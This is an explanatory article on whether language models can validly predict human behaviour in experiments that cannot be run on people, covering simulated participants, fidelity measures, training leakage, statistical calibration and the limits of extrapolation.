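# Checking language models' predictions of human behaviour where no human data exist

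## What it means to predict human conduct without human data

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next in a text. Psychologists, economists and political scientists now use them as stand-ins for the people they study. A researcher gives the model a description of a person and a situation, then records its output in place of that person's answer. Most of this work concerns questions that researchers can also put to people, such as how much of $10 they would offer a stranger, so researchers can compare the model's answers with human ones.

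Researchers sometimes cannot check a model's prediction against human data. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of adults would go on obeying an order to hurt another person if they could see that the injuries were real. No ethics board would approve the study. A language model will still produce a percentage, but there is no human result to compare it with. The target condition is the situation whose human outcome the researcher wants to know and for which no human data exist. Fidelity is how closely a model's predictions match what people do, on some stated measure. Nobody can measure fidelity in the target condition, so any reason to believe the percentage has to come from other studies, milder versions of the situation, records of real events or examination of the model.

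### Playing a person and forecasting a result

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes the usual prompt (the text the user gives the model) as having three parts: a description of a person or group, such as American women over 40; a stimulus, such as a short story; and a questionnaire. A language model that answers such a prompt is a simulated participant. To get a sample, the researcher varies the description between runs, or repeats the same prompt and relies on the randomness in the model's output. For the obedience question, the researcher could combine a thousand descriptions of adults with one account of the order and the injuries, and ask each time whether the person would continue. The prediction would be the share of "yes" answers.

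Descriptions range from a name to a life story. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, varied people's names when they ran classic experiments, including Milgram's obedience study, on several models. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, report that Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for one to two hours each and put the transcripts into the prompts. The choice of description can determine the result. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses; if the second player refuses, both get nothing. According to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review, Mei and colleagues found that a model in the role of a mathematician accepted offers as low as $1, while in the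 role of a legislator it mostly demanded $50 out of $100.

It is also unclear whom the model represents when it answers. The economics review sets out three readings. If the model represents one typical person, a thousand runs are a thousand answers from the same respondent, and 65% "yes" is little evidence of what share of people would obey. If it represents the whole population, each run is a random draw and 65% is an estimate of that share. If it holds many identities that a description can call up, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the descriptions match the population. Mei and colleagues' results count against the population reading, since the models' answers varied far less than people's and usually had a single peak where human answers had several.

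A researcher can also leave out the role-play and ask the model to forecast what percentage of participants in a study of this design would continue, so that one answer covers the whole sample. Anthis and colleagues recommend having the model predict as an expert where its tendency to please the user distorts the answers it gives in a role. That tendency comes largely from the further training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant model. The two methods can give very different results. A model might refuse in all of a thousand roles and still forecast that most people would obey, because its training text includes reports of obedience studies. Drawing directly on published findings helps the forecast as long as the target condition resembles those already studied.

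### Why the data are missing

Some events, such as building collapses, are rare, and researchers cannot stage them. When they happen, they leave survivors, camera footage and casualty figures, so researchers can check a prediction against at least a partial record of what people did. The record has gaps, and people were not randomly assigned to be in the building.

Danger is a separate obstacle. Testing how drivers react when their brakes fail on a busy motorway would put lives at risk even if every driver had agreed to take part. Researchers can study less dangerous versions of the situation, for instance in a driving simulator, and measure how behaviour changes as the apparent danger increases. They must then extrapolate from these milder versions to the real one.

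A test may carry little physical risk and still be forbidden because it would deceive or degrade the participants. Ethical rules have tightened over the decades, so some designs that are now forbidden were used in older studies. For others, an ethics board will approve a milder version. Ordering participants to cause real injury is both dangerous and forbidden, and the indirect evidence on how people would respond comes from studies in which the injury was faked.

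Finally, the situation may never have occurred. It may involve an invention or institution that does not exist yet, or a past event with one thing changed. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) describes a simulated social network based on a Facebook experiment on 61 million users during the 2010 American election. "The 2010 election happens only once", Sadegh Shirani told the Stanford Graduate School of Business, but the researchers can rerun the simulated campaign as often as they like. The original experiment provides human data on a closely related situation. For a wholly new institution there are no such data, and a researcher has to argue that some known situation is similar enough, without any record of the new one to support the argument.

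### Who proposes it, and on what grounds

According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), Kozlowski and Evans (2025) suggest that evidence that simulated participants are interchangeable with human ones in one context may be enough to justify using them where human results are difficult or impossible to obtain. Simulated participants could answer questionnaires too long for people to finish, help researchers study past or future attitudes, and take part in ethically riskier versions of well-known designs. One such design is the Stanford Prison experiment, the 1971 study in which students played guards and prisoners in a mock jail until the organisers stopped it early. In a simulation, the researcher could make the regime harsher step by step without anyone suffering.

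Researchers who follow this validate-then-simulate reasoning show that a model matches people in one setting, then use it alone in a related one. Kozlowski and Evans have themselves described obstacles to this approach. Anthis and colleagues, a group that includes both of them, cite their work for the point that models have little contact with the physical world and learn from text without a clear order in time, so they represent space and time differently from people. This difference is a problem when models are used to study past and future attitudes.

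The economist John Horton made a similar proposal in 2023. He suggested using language models as sandbox laboratories for conditions that researchers could not credibly create with human subjects, and compared them to the artificial economies of economic theory, in which one can try out a ruinous policy without harming anyone. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* accepts that models are useful to behavioural science only if they answer reliably where data are missing, but questions the comparison with theory. A theory's predictions follow from its assumptions, so a result in one setting constrains what the theory can predict in the next. No comparable assumptions link a language model's answers in a new task to its answers in an old one. The review allows that a model may have distilled some general representation of what people are like, which could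 keep its answers consistent across settings, but researchers would need evidence that it has.

Jessica Hullman (2025), in *LLMs as behavioral study participants*, distinguishes filling in missing answers from extrapolating to new scenarios. A model may do well at supplying answers that some respondents left out of a survey, because it can draw on the surrounding answers. A new scenario has no such answers, and she asks how anyone could expect to accurately simulate a distribution they have never observed.

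Many supporters of simulation propose more limited uses for it than Kozlowski and Evans do. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) says simulation can usefully cover scenarios that would be impermissible with real participants, but limits the results to generating hypotheses and exploring populations. Anthis and colleagues likewise endorse pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false ones. This advice is sensible when a human study follows, but none can follow in a forbidden condition, so the hypothesis remains untested in humans even if many people quote it as a finding.

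### Levels of fidelity

"The model predicts human behaviour" can mean several things, some much stronger than others. The weakest claim is that the model gets the direction of an effect right, for instance that more people obey when they cannot see the victim. In the largest comparison of this kind that Hullman and colleagues describe, which covers 156 published studies, the models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A model that predicts effects nearly everywhere will do well on any collection of studies that mostly found effects.

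Effect size is how much an outcome differs between two conditions of an experiment. Researchers often report the correlation between the effects that models predict and the effects found in humans. Hullman and colleagues give correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.85 for two large collections of experiments. In both, the predicted effects were too large on average. Correlation does not reflect this error, because a model that doubled every effect would still correlate perfectly with the human results.

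Language models can also understate how much people's answers vary. Anthis and colleagues describe a game in which each player names a number from 11 to 20, receives that many points, and gets 20 more if the number is exactly one below the opponent's. People's choices ranged widely, with a median of 17, while the models almost always chose 19 or 20. In *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026) found that models simulating American partisans captured the broad orientation of each camp but understated the disagreement inside it. Too little variation also distorts estimates of effect size, because researchers commonly divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers scatter. If two groups of people differ by 2 points with a standard deviation of 10, the standardised effect is 0.2. If a model predicts the same difference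 with half the standard deviation, the effect is 0.4.

Predicting an individual's answers is harder still. Park and colleagues' simulated participants, built from interviews, reproduced people's survey answers 85% as well as the people reproduced their own two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, the model matches 68%. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gave simulated copies of individuals each person's answers to over 500 earlier questions, but the copies' answers to new questions correlated with the person's own at only 0.20 on average. Part of the gap may come from the different measures, since a model can match many answers by giving the most common ones, but the correlation is high only if the model tracks how people differ.

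Conduct also unfolds over time. In a task with repeated choices, a researcher can give the model a person's real earlier choices and ask it to predict the next one. Hullman and colleagues describe how Binz and colleagues also had their model Centaur, which was trained on data from psychology experiments, continue from its own earlier answers, and compared the resulting sequences with people's. When a model continues from its own answers, early mistakes can lead to later ones. If an order escalates in stages, a model could correctly predict the final share of people who obey but be wrong about when the others stop. A model may also match people's opinions but not their actions. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in healthcare, reports that models reliably reproduced human responses at certain stages of thought but deviated systematically on consequential decisions.

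The obedience question is about what share of people would obey, so predicting only the direction of an effect would not answer it. A model could correctly predict that visible injuries reduce obedience but be unable to predict whether they reduce it to 50% or to 5%.

### Scoring rare conduct

Much of the conduct that interests researchers here is rare, which makes the most familiar score, the percentage of correct predictions, misleading. If one person in a thousand would loot after an earthquake, a prediction that nobody will loot is correct for 99.9% of people but identifies no looters.

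Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, show the problem in real data. They asked 1,511 people in Serbia how they would react to 56 social media posts: like, dislike, comment, share or no reaction. They used each person's other survey answers to write descriptions of that person at three levels of detail, gave these to 27 language models, and had each model react to the same posts in that person's role. They scored each of the five reactions separately as present or absent. The last column below shows the score for always predicting that the reaction is absent, which can be calculated from how often people chose it.

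| Reaction | People chose it | Models chose it | Models correct | "Always absent" correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 43.9% | 45.6% | 55.8% | 56.1% |
| No reaction | 30.3% | 17.0% | 59.8% | 69.7% |
| Dislike | 19.7% | 35.5% | 61.5% | 80.3% |
| Comment | 6.8% | 11.8% | 83.2% | 93.2% |
| Share | 2.8% | 3.8% | 93.1% | 97.2% |
| Average | | | 70.7% | 79.3% |

The models score lower than the empty rule on every line. The rule is not a possible answer, because participants had to pick at least one of five options, including "no reaction". The models' best score, 93.1% on sharing, is also the least informative. People shared in 278 of 10,000 cases, so predicting that nobody shares would be wrong 278 times, while the models were wrong 687 times. As an estimate of how common sharing is, the models' 3.8% is more than a third too high but still better than zero.

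For a second test Bojić and colleagues kept only the cases in which a person had chosen like or dislike, and asked four of the models for one or the other. People chose "like" 69.7% of the time, so a rule of always predicting "like" scores 69.7%. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, scored 67.0%. Per 1,000 cases, it recognised 186 of the 303 dislikes and 484 of the 697 likes, missed 117 dislikes and wrongly predicted 213. The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four counts. It multiplies the two kinds of correct prediction, subtracts the product of the two kinds of error, and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals (dislikes predicted, actual dislikes, likes predicted, actual likes):

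(186 × 484 − 117 × 213) / √(399 × 303 × 601 × 697) ≈ 0.29

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and any rule that ignores the person and the post scores 0. The model beats "always like" on this measure, although "always like" had the higher raw percentage. When GPT-5.2 predicted a dislike, it was right 47% of the time, compared with 30% for a random guess.

The signal is real but weak, and it concerns what people said in a survey that they would do. A simple statistical classifier using the words in the posts and descriptions reached 0.36, but it had the advantage of learning from the same participants' reactions to other posts. No such reactions exist for a target condition.

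## What can be inferred from tests under other conditions

Researchers who have no human answers for a target condition can still test a model in conditions where people can take part. A good score there is evidence about the target condition only if they have some reason, other than the score itself, to expect similar accuracy in both.

### Two models that fit the same data

Suppose researchers grade an obedience experiment by how severe an injury the experimenter orders participants to cause, from level 1, a brief sting, to level 9, a visible and permanent injury. An ethics board allows only levels 1 to 5. The researchers find that 90% of people obey at level 1 and that the rate falls by 5 percentage points at each level after that. Two models' predictions match these results exactly.

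| Severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who obeyed | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% | 70% | – | – | – | – |
| Steady model | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% | 70% | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| Threshold model | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% | 70% | 65% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the steady model, each level lowers obedience by the same amount. In the threshold model, obedience collapses at level 7, perhaps because people there stop believing that the experimenter can be right. Both models get the same score on any measure calculated from levels 1 to 5, including direction, effect size and correlation. A single human result at level 7 would distinguish them, but testing ten times as many people at levels 1 to 5 or adding level 6 would not.

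Researchers can narrow the range of possible answers by adding assumptions. If obedience never rises with severity, it is at most 70% at level 9. If it also never falls by more than 10 points from one level to the next, it is at least 70 − 4 × 10 = 30%. With a limit of 20 points per level, the minimum is zero. The width of the range therefore depends on how steep a fall the researchers rule out. They cannot determine the right limit from the observed levels, because obedience falls by 5 points per level there in both models.

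*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024), a framework for using such models in economics, describes two models that predicted well without learning the structure behind the data. One was trained on the turn-by-turn routes of New York taxis and predicted the next turn with high accuracy, but the street map that researchers reconstructed from its predictions looked nothing like Manhattan. The other was trained on planetary orbits and predicted the planets' movements accurately, but it relied on shortcuts instead of the law of gravity and failed on cases unlike those in its training data. Each model had learned one narrow task, so these cases show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is in models trained on all kinds of text.

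### No training leakage

Ludwig and colleagues treat a language model as a black box and identify two conditions that must hold for researchers to rely on its outputs. First, there must be no training leakage, meaning that a test's materials or results must not appear in the model's training data. Second, the model's errors must not change the quantity that the researcher wants to estimate.

Leakage matters because researchers test a model on some cases to learn how well it does on a wider set. In the framework's formula, the error on the tested cases differs from the error on the wider set by an extra term. That term is zero if a case's selection for the test is unrelated to whether it was in the training data, or if being in the training data is unrelated to how well the model does. Ludwig and colleagues compare it to omitted variable bias, where the omitted variable is what the model has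 already read. A researcher makes the same kind of mistake by blaming coffee for an illness when coffee drinkers also smoke more.

One study tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for leakage using short descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016. The model correctly predicted whether a bill passed the House in 91.2% of cases and the Senate in 92.5%. Because so few bills pass, always predicting failure would have scored 92.6% and 94.0%. A second test gave better evidence of leakage. GPT-4o saw only the first half of each description and had to complete it. It completed 344 of them word for word, and still completed 330 when told to ignore anything later than the bill's introduction. In another study, which the first cites, Llama 2, a model from Meta, was asked to predict companies' risks from conference calls held in late 2019. It mentioned Covid-19 in more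 than a quarter of cases.

A model may predict the results of permitted experiments well because those results were in its training data. Accounts of Milgram's obedience study are common in textbooks and on websites, so a model could reproduce the results at the milder levels even though it could not do so at level 9, where no results exist. Its score at the milder levels would then overstate its accuracy at level 9. Hullman and colleagues make the general point that if a model was trained on the scenarios used to validate it but not on those it will simulate, researchers should not expect it to resemble people equally closely in both.

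Researchers can avoid leakage by testing a model with published, fixed weights (the numbers it learned in training) only on studies that appeared later, or by using documents that were never public. They can also define a complete set of scenarios and draw test cases from it at random. Hullman and colleagues describe how Manning and Horton did this with economic games, generating the set by varying features such as the number of players. Random selection makes the test score a fair estimate for the whole set, even if the model has memorised part of it, but only if every scenario has some chance of selection. Forbidden scenarios have none, so a random sample of permitted scenarios gives a fair estimate only for permitted scenarios.

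### Errors that change the answer

The condition on errors is harder to meet, because it depends on how the errors differ between cases as well as on their size. Suppose 70% of people obey when they cannot see the victim and 60% when they can, a difference of 10 points. A model predicts 72% and 58%. Each prediction is off by only 2 points and the errors average zero, yet the predicted difference is 14 points, 40% too large. Had the model been 2 points too high in both cases, it would have predicted the difference correctly, and the errors would have mattered only for questions about the overall rate.

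Ludwig and colleagues prove a general version of this. If no prediction is off by more than some amount, the final estimate is off by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. Within that limit, some possible models will always have errors that correlate with the variables under study and distort the estimate. Only a model with no error is safe for every analysis. Most researchers can accept a much looser standard. Someone who wants to know whether obedience at level 9 is nearer 50% or 5% could tolerate an error of 10 points. But confirming that the error at level 9 is within even this loose limit requires human answers at level 9. Hullman and colleagues note that a researcher who could be confident of meeting the condition would no longer need the simulation.

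*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) examines how errors in a language model's labels distort later estimates, in a setting where the distortion is easy to measure. Social scientists often have a model sort documents into categories, then use the labels in a regression to estimate how one variable changes with another. In a simulation by Egami's group, reported by Hullman and colleagues, the labels were 90% accurate, but the resulting estimate was off by roughly 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95 times in 100, contained it only about 40 times.

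When a model is wrong on average, simulating more participants makes the confidence interval more likely to exclude the true value. Suppose 50% of people would obey and the model's rate is 55%. With 100 simulated participants, the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 65% and includes the true rate. With 10,000, it runs from 54% to 56% and excludes it. The interval accounts for variation in the model's answers from run to run, but not for the model being wrong on average. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) traces all failures of this kind either to bias, where predictions shift the quantity of interest or distort relationships between variables, or to ignored variance, where researchers treat predictions as if they were as certain as observations.

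Without human answers, researchers cannot reliably estimate the errors by comparing models or prompts with one another. Ludwig and colleagues tried five models with nine prompts each on financial news headlines, and found that the estimated link between good or bad news and later share prices changed in size and sometimes in direction. Averaging across the combinations would remove the errors only if they were independent, but the models learned from much of the same text and tend to make the same mistakes. Ludwig and colleagues recommend collecting a small human sample, which is sound advice for researchers short of money or time but doesn't help if an ethics board has refused permission.

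### From a validated setting to a new one

Hullman and colleagues use these two conditions to criticise the validate-then-simulate approach. Its users offer many kinds of evidence that a model resembles people: it reproduces the direction of known effects, its answers correlate with human ones, or human judges cannot tell its answers from real ones. Their conclusions vary even more. Some apply a validated model to the same game with a different number of rounds, while Centaur's developers described it as able to predict behaviour in "any experiment expressible in natural language". Hullman and colleagues object that none of this evidence sets limits on the size or pattern of the model's errors in a setting without human data. They also found that validation studies rarely check for leakage, and that only one of 53 studies in a recent review compared models with people on new scenarios.

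Fidelity changes between settings. In the comparison with 156 published studies, the rate at which models reproduced main effects fell from 77% to 42% when the study concerned socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. Experiments that ethics boards forbid are likely to be sensitive too, so an average score over ordinary studies probably overstates how well models would predict their results.

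How well a model predicts human behaviour can depend heavily on the outcome being predicted, even when the population and style of prompt stay the same. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, measured a language model's knowledge by how many human observations a conventional machine-learning program needs to predict as well as the model does. They gave the model descriptions of respondents to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. The conventional program needed about 20 observations to match the model on hourly wages and about 600 to match it on homeownership. A researcher who had validated the model on homeownership would have had little warning of how poorly it predicted wages, and would have needed human data on wages to find out.

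A defender of validate-then-simulate can reply that psychologists routinely extrapolate. They draw conclusions about adults in general from tests on students, and about real injuries from staged ones. A ban on generalising without data from the new setting would rule out much of psychology. Hullman and colleagues ask only that researchers state and defend the assumptions on which a generalisation depends. When generalising from one group of people to another, researchers usually assume that similar creatures respond to similar situations in similar ways, and a good deal of evidence supports this.

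Success on a test is weaker evidence of general ability in a language model than in a person. Ludwig and colleagues give the example of a model that could reliably calculate (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)x + 31. A person who can do the first calculation can also do the second. The example dates from 2024, and newer models are much better at arithmetic, but a model may still pass a test only because the test is familiar.

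### Correcting a model with human answers

Statistical calibration replaces the hope that a model is accurate with a measurement of how inaccurate it is. It starts from an identity that holds for any model, good or bad:

average human answer = average prediction + average of (human answer − prediction)

Researchers can estimate the average prediction very precisely, because simulated participants cost almost nothing. They estimate the average difference between the model's prediction and the person's answer from a smaller set of cases for which they have both.

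Suppose researchers study a permitted version of the obedience experiment in which the orders come by telephone. They simulate 10,000 members of a population, and the model predicts that 60% of them will obey. They also run the experiment with 200 people drawn at random from that population and have the model predict what each one will do. The model predicts that 62% of the 200 will obey, but 44% do. Its predictions for the sample are 18 points too high on average, so the corrected estimate for the population is 60 − 18 = 42%. This is lower than the 44% from the human sample alone because the model predicted slightly more obedience in the sample than in the population, which suggests that the sample happened to contain too many obedient people.

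Whether the correction improves on the human sample depends on how well the model predicts individuals. Suppose that 72 of the 200 people obeyed as predicted, 60 refused as predicted, 16 obeyed against the prediction and 52 refused against it. The human average has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 3.5 points. The fully corrected estimate has one of 4.0 points, so on average it is right but it is noisier than using the people alone. Prediction-powered inference deals with this by giving the model less weight:

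estimate = 44 − weight × (62 − 60)

A weight of 1 gives the full correction and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The estimate here is most precise at a weight of about 0.36, which gives 43.3% with a standard error of 3.3 points. That is about the precision the researchers would have got by testing 230 people instead of 200.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) lists prediction-powered inference as one of the two most prominent methods of this kind. The other is Egami and colleagues' design-based supervised learning, which in the simplest case amounts to the full correction. Gains in practice have been about as modest as in the example. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. Later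 applications have done little better. In *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman puts the gain at up to about 15%, and says it is small partly because human behaviour is too variable for any model to predict closely.

Calibration also works for differences between conditions. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) derives estimates of a treatment's average effect for experiments in which researchers observe some participants' outcomes and have predictions for all of them. The estimates are unbiased even in small samples, whatever the quality of the model. But correcting the predictions requires observed outcomes from people in both conditions, so it can't be done if one condition is forbidden.

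### Borrowing a correction

The target condition has no cases with both a model prediction and a human result, so the average difference between the two is undefined (zero divided by zero). Suppose the model predicts that 30% of people would obey there. The missing correction is +20 points if the true rate is 50% and −25 points if it is 5%. Every true rate from 0% to 100% corresponds to some correction, and the 30% prediction gives no reason to favour one rate over another.

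The method of Egami and colleagues does not apply where no human data exist, because it assumes that every case has a known, non-zero chance of receiving a human answer. Under that assumption, researchers can correct for an unbalanced sample by weighting each answer by one divided by its chance of being collected. If older people had half the usual chance of taking part, for example, each older participant counts double. In a condition where nobody may take part, the chance is zero and the weight is undefined.

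The remaining option is to correct the prediction using the error measured in another condition. In the telephone experiment the model was 18 points too high, so the researchers might subtract 18 points from its 30% and report 12%. This assumes that the average error is the same in both conditions. They could equally assume that the ratio of human to predicted obedience stays at 44 to 62, which turns 30% into 21%. Or they could hold constant the ratio between the human and the predicted odds of obeying, which gives 17%. All three answers come from the same 200 people and the same model. Subtraction would give a negative percentage if the model's prediction for the target condition were 10%.

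Testing more permitted conditions would help to choose among these rules. If the model is 18 points too high at each of five levels of severity, a constant error looks more plausible than a constant ratio. But this still extrapolates the model's error instead of people's obedience, and the error can have a threshold too. If people behave as in the threshold model, a steady model that is right up to level 6 is 55 points too high at level 7.

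### A limit on the error in a new setting

Computer scientists study a similar problem under the name of domain adaptation, where a program learns a rule from one kind of data and then applies it to another. Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved an upper limit on how often a rule can be wrong in the new setting. For yes-or-no predictions it has three parts:

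error at the target ≤ error in the tested conditions + divergence + joint error

Researchers know the error in the tested conditions from human answers there. Two rules may disagree with each other more often, or less often, in the tested conditions than at the target. Divergence is the largest such difference among all pairs of the rules under consideration. Researchers can estimate it without human answers at the target, because they need only descriptions of the situations and the rules' predictions for them.

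Joint error is the part that depends on how people behave at the target, so without human answers there the researcher has to assume it. It is the lowest total any one of the rules can achieve when its error in the tested conditions is added to its error at the target. If the error in the tested conditions is 10%, divergence is 15 points and joint error is 5 points, the rule is wrong at the target at most 30% of the time. That limit holds only if the true joint error is no higher than the assumed 5 points.

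In the obedience example, reducing the part of the limit that comes from divergence can increase the part that comes from joint error. Suppose two rules give the same yes-or-no prediction at every tested level and opposite predictions at level 9. They disagree 0% of the time in the tested conditions and 100% at the target, so divergence is 100 points, and the theorem guarantees only that the error is no more than 100%. A researcher can reduce divergence, which can be calculated, by excluding rules with a threshold. But if people do have a threshold, none of the remaining rules fits both the milder levels and level 9, so joint error, which nobody can calculate, becomes large.

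The theorem gives a worst case, and a model's actual error may be far lower. The theorem is most informative when the set of rules is small and the two settings are very similar. A language model can represent an enormous variety of rules, which tends to make the divergence between the settings large.

### The extrapolator's circle

The same difficulty arises in medicine, where researchers test substances on animals because they may not test them on people. The philosopher Daniel Steel called it the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book on extrapolation in biology and social science. To learn about people from rats, a researcher needs evidence that rats and people are alike in the relevant ways. If the researcher can get that evidence only by observing the effect in people, the study on rats is unnecessary.

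Steel's solution is to compare mechanisms. The researcher works out the steps by which the effect comes about in the substitute, identifies those at which substitute and target are most likely to differ, and examines only those steps in the target. An early difference matters only if it affects what happens later, so checking one late step can replace checking several earlier ones. One of his examples is aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould that grows on crops such as peanuts. It causes liver cancer readily in rats and hardly at all in mice. Researchers may not feed it to people to see which animal they resemble, but they can compare how the liver breaks the poison down in each species and how much DNA damage follows, and on those steps people are closer to rats than to mice.

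This could help researchers extrapolate from permitted to forbidden obedience experiments. Suppose the threshold exists because participants stop trusting the experimenter. Trust might then fall sharply between levels 3 and 5, while obedience is still declining by a steady 5 points. If researchers ask participants about trust at the permitted levels and find such a fall, the threshold model becomes more credible, even though both models predict the same obedience at those levels. Such evidence is better for predicting that obedience will drop abruptly than for predicting whether it will drop to 40% or 5%.

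The argument from a shared mechanism offers less support for inferences from language models to people. A participant who hears a scream may feel sick, worry about being blamed and look for a way out of the room. A language model calculates likely text from a written description, and researchers have no established way of matching the stages of that calculation to the participant's reactions. The model's answer may still be right, since people have written a great deal about fear and blame and the model was trained on that writing. But a researcher who defends the answer by appealing to a shared mechanism must first show that the mechanism exists.

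### How much a passed test proves

Passing a test under other conditions might make it more likely that a model is right about the target condition, though it doesn't guarantee it. How much more likely depends on how often a model that is wrong about the target would also pass.

Call a model faithful if its prediction for the target condition is close to what people would do. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a model is faithful or unfaithful. Faithful models pass a certain ordinary test 95% of the time, and unfaithful ones 85% of the time, because the test concerns everyday behaviour that most models get right. Out of 200 models, half of them faithful, 95 faithful and 85 unfaithful ones would pass. The chance that a model is faithful, given that it passed, is

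95 / (95 + 85) ≈ 53%

The pass has moved the researcher's belief by 3 percentage points. A failure would have moved it much further. 5 faithful and 15 unfaithful models fail, so a failed model has a 25% chance of being faithful.

Repeating the test on similar material adds less evidence than it seems to. Ten passes would raise the belief to about 75% if they were independent. But if an unfaithful model passes the first test because it was trained on the published literature, it will probably pass the next nine for the same reason. The steady and threshold models both pass every test at levels 1 to 5, so passes at those levels should not change anyone's belief about which model is right.

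The percentages in this example are invented, but some real tests are even less informative. In the comparison with 156 studies, the highest rate at which a model reproduced real effects was almost the same as the highest rate at which a model produced effects that people did not show. If one model had both rates, finding an effect in its simulations would be almost no evidence that people show it too.

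A researcher can learn much more from a harder test. If unfaithful models passed only 20% of the time, a pass would raise the same 50% belief to about 83%. Such a test has to use conditions in which faithful and unfaithful models make different predictions. The predictions of the steady and threshold models first differ at level 7.

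## Tests on studies and kinds of task the model has not seen

The simplest way to avoid training leakage is to test a model on a held-out study, one whose results it could not have seen. Researchers who train their own model can also test it on a held-out paradigm, a whole kind of experimental task left out of training, to see whether what it learned from other tasks carries over.

### Survey experiments and human forecasters

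*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, published in *Nature* in July 2026, is a large test on held-out studies. It uses 70 preregistered survey experiments run on nationally representative samples of Americans. The experiments had 119,330 participants and yielded 469 effects.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4. According to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, a report in the German newspaper taz, they gave it each study's design and answer scales, along with profiles of invented participants that listed age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook. GPT-4 then answered as each participant, and the researchers compared the simulated answers across conditions to get a predicted effect.

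The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, even for studies that nobody had published or posted online before GPT-4's training cut-off. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports correlations of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies in an earlier version of the archive, which had 476 effects and 105,165 participants. If GPT-4 had merely repeated results from its training data, it should have done worse on the unpublished studies. But its training data may still have included many similar experiments, since a new study may only test a new message about a familiar policy.

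GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people asked to predict the same results. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, had found the same in a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, and the average forecasts of 119 experts at 0.87. Forecasts from the older GPT-3.5 correlated at only 0.07. A researcher with no human data might therefore give GPT-4's prediction roughly as much weight as a panel's average guess. Such a guess is some evidence, but few people would treat it as a finding about an experiment that researchers are not allowed to run.

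GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects. Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the *Nature* study that it predicted effects around twice as large as the real ones. Human forecasters also overestimated the effects, according to taz. Combining the two kinds of forecast was more accurate than using either alone, but it cannot correct an overestimate that both share.

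The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, large studies that compare many treatments for the same problem at once. These had 606 effects, and some measured behaviour in the field instead of answers to a survey. The correlations were lower, though still similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. (The 2024 working paper had used nine megastudies with 346 effects.)

A lower correlation may mean that the model is less accurate about behaviour than about survey answers, but it can also appear when accuracy has not changed. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.06 and are unrelated to the real effects. If the real effects have a standard deviation of 0.10, the correlation is

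0.10 / √(0.10² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.86

If the treatments resemble one another and their effects have a standard deviation of only 0.03, the same errors give

0.03 / √(0.03² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.45

Treatments in a megastudy often resemble one another because they all aim at the same outcome. To find out whether a model predicts less accurately on less familiar material, researchers need to compare the size of its errors as well as the correlations.

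### Results that appeared after the training cut-off

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), Eva Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto, measured the size of errors made by much newer models. She gave them the registered plans of economic studies, most of them randomised experiments, and asked them to predict the effect of each treatment rather than play participants. The studies' results first became public in 2026, after the cut-off of the model making the forecast.

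She took more care over leakage than most researchers in this field. She searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts, CVs and press reports, and excluded a paper if any of its findings had appeared too soon. She gave the models no internet access and required them to flag any result they recalled. They flagged some results from papers she had already excluded, but none from the papers she kept.

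The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was eligible for 862 questions from 21 papers. Vivalt reports errors in standard deviations of the outcome and compares them with the errors of two rules that don't use a model.

| Forecast | Median absolute error | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
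| Always zero | – | – | 0.040 |

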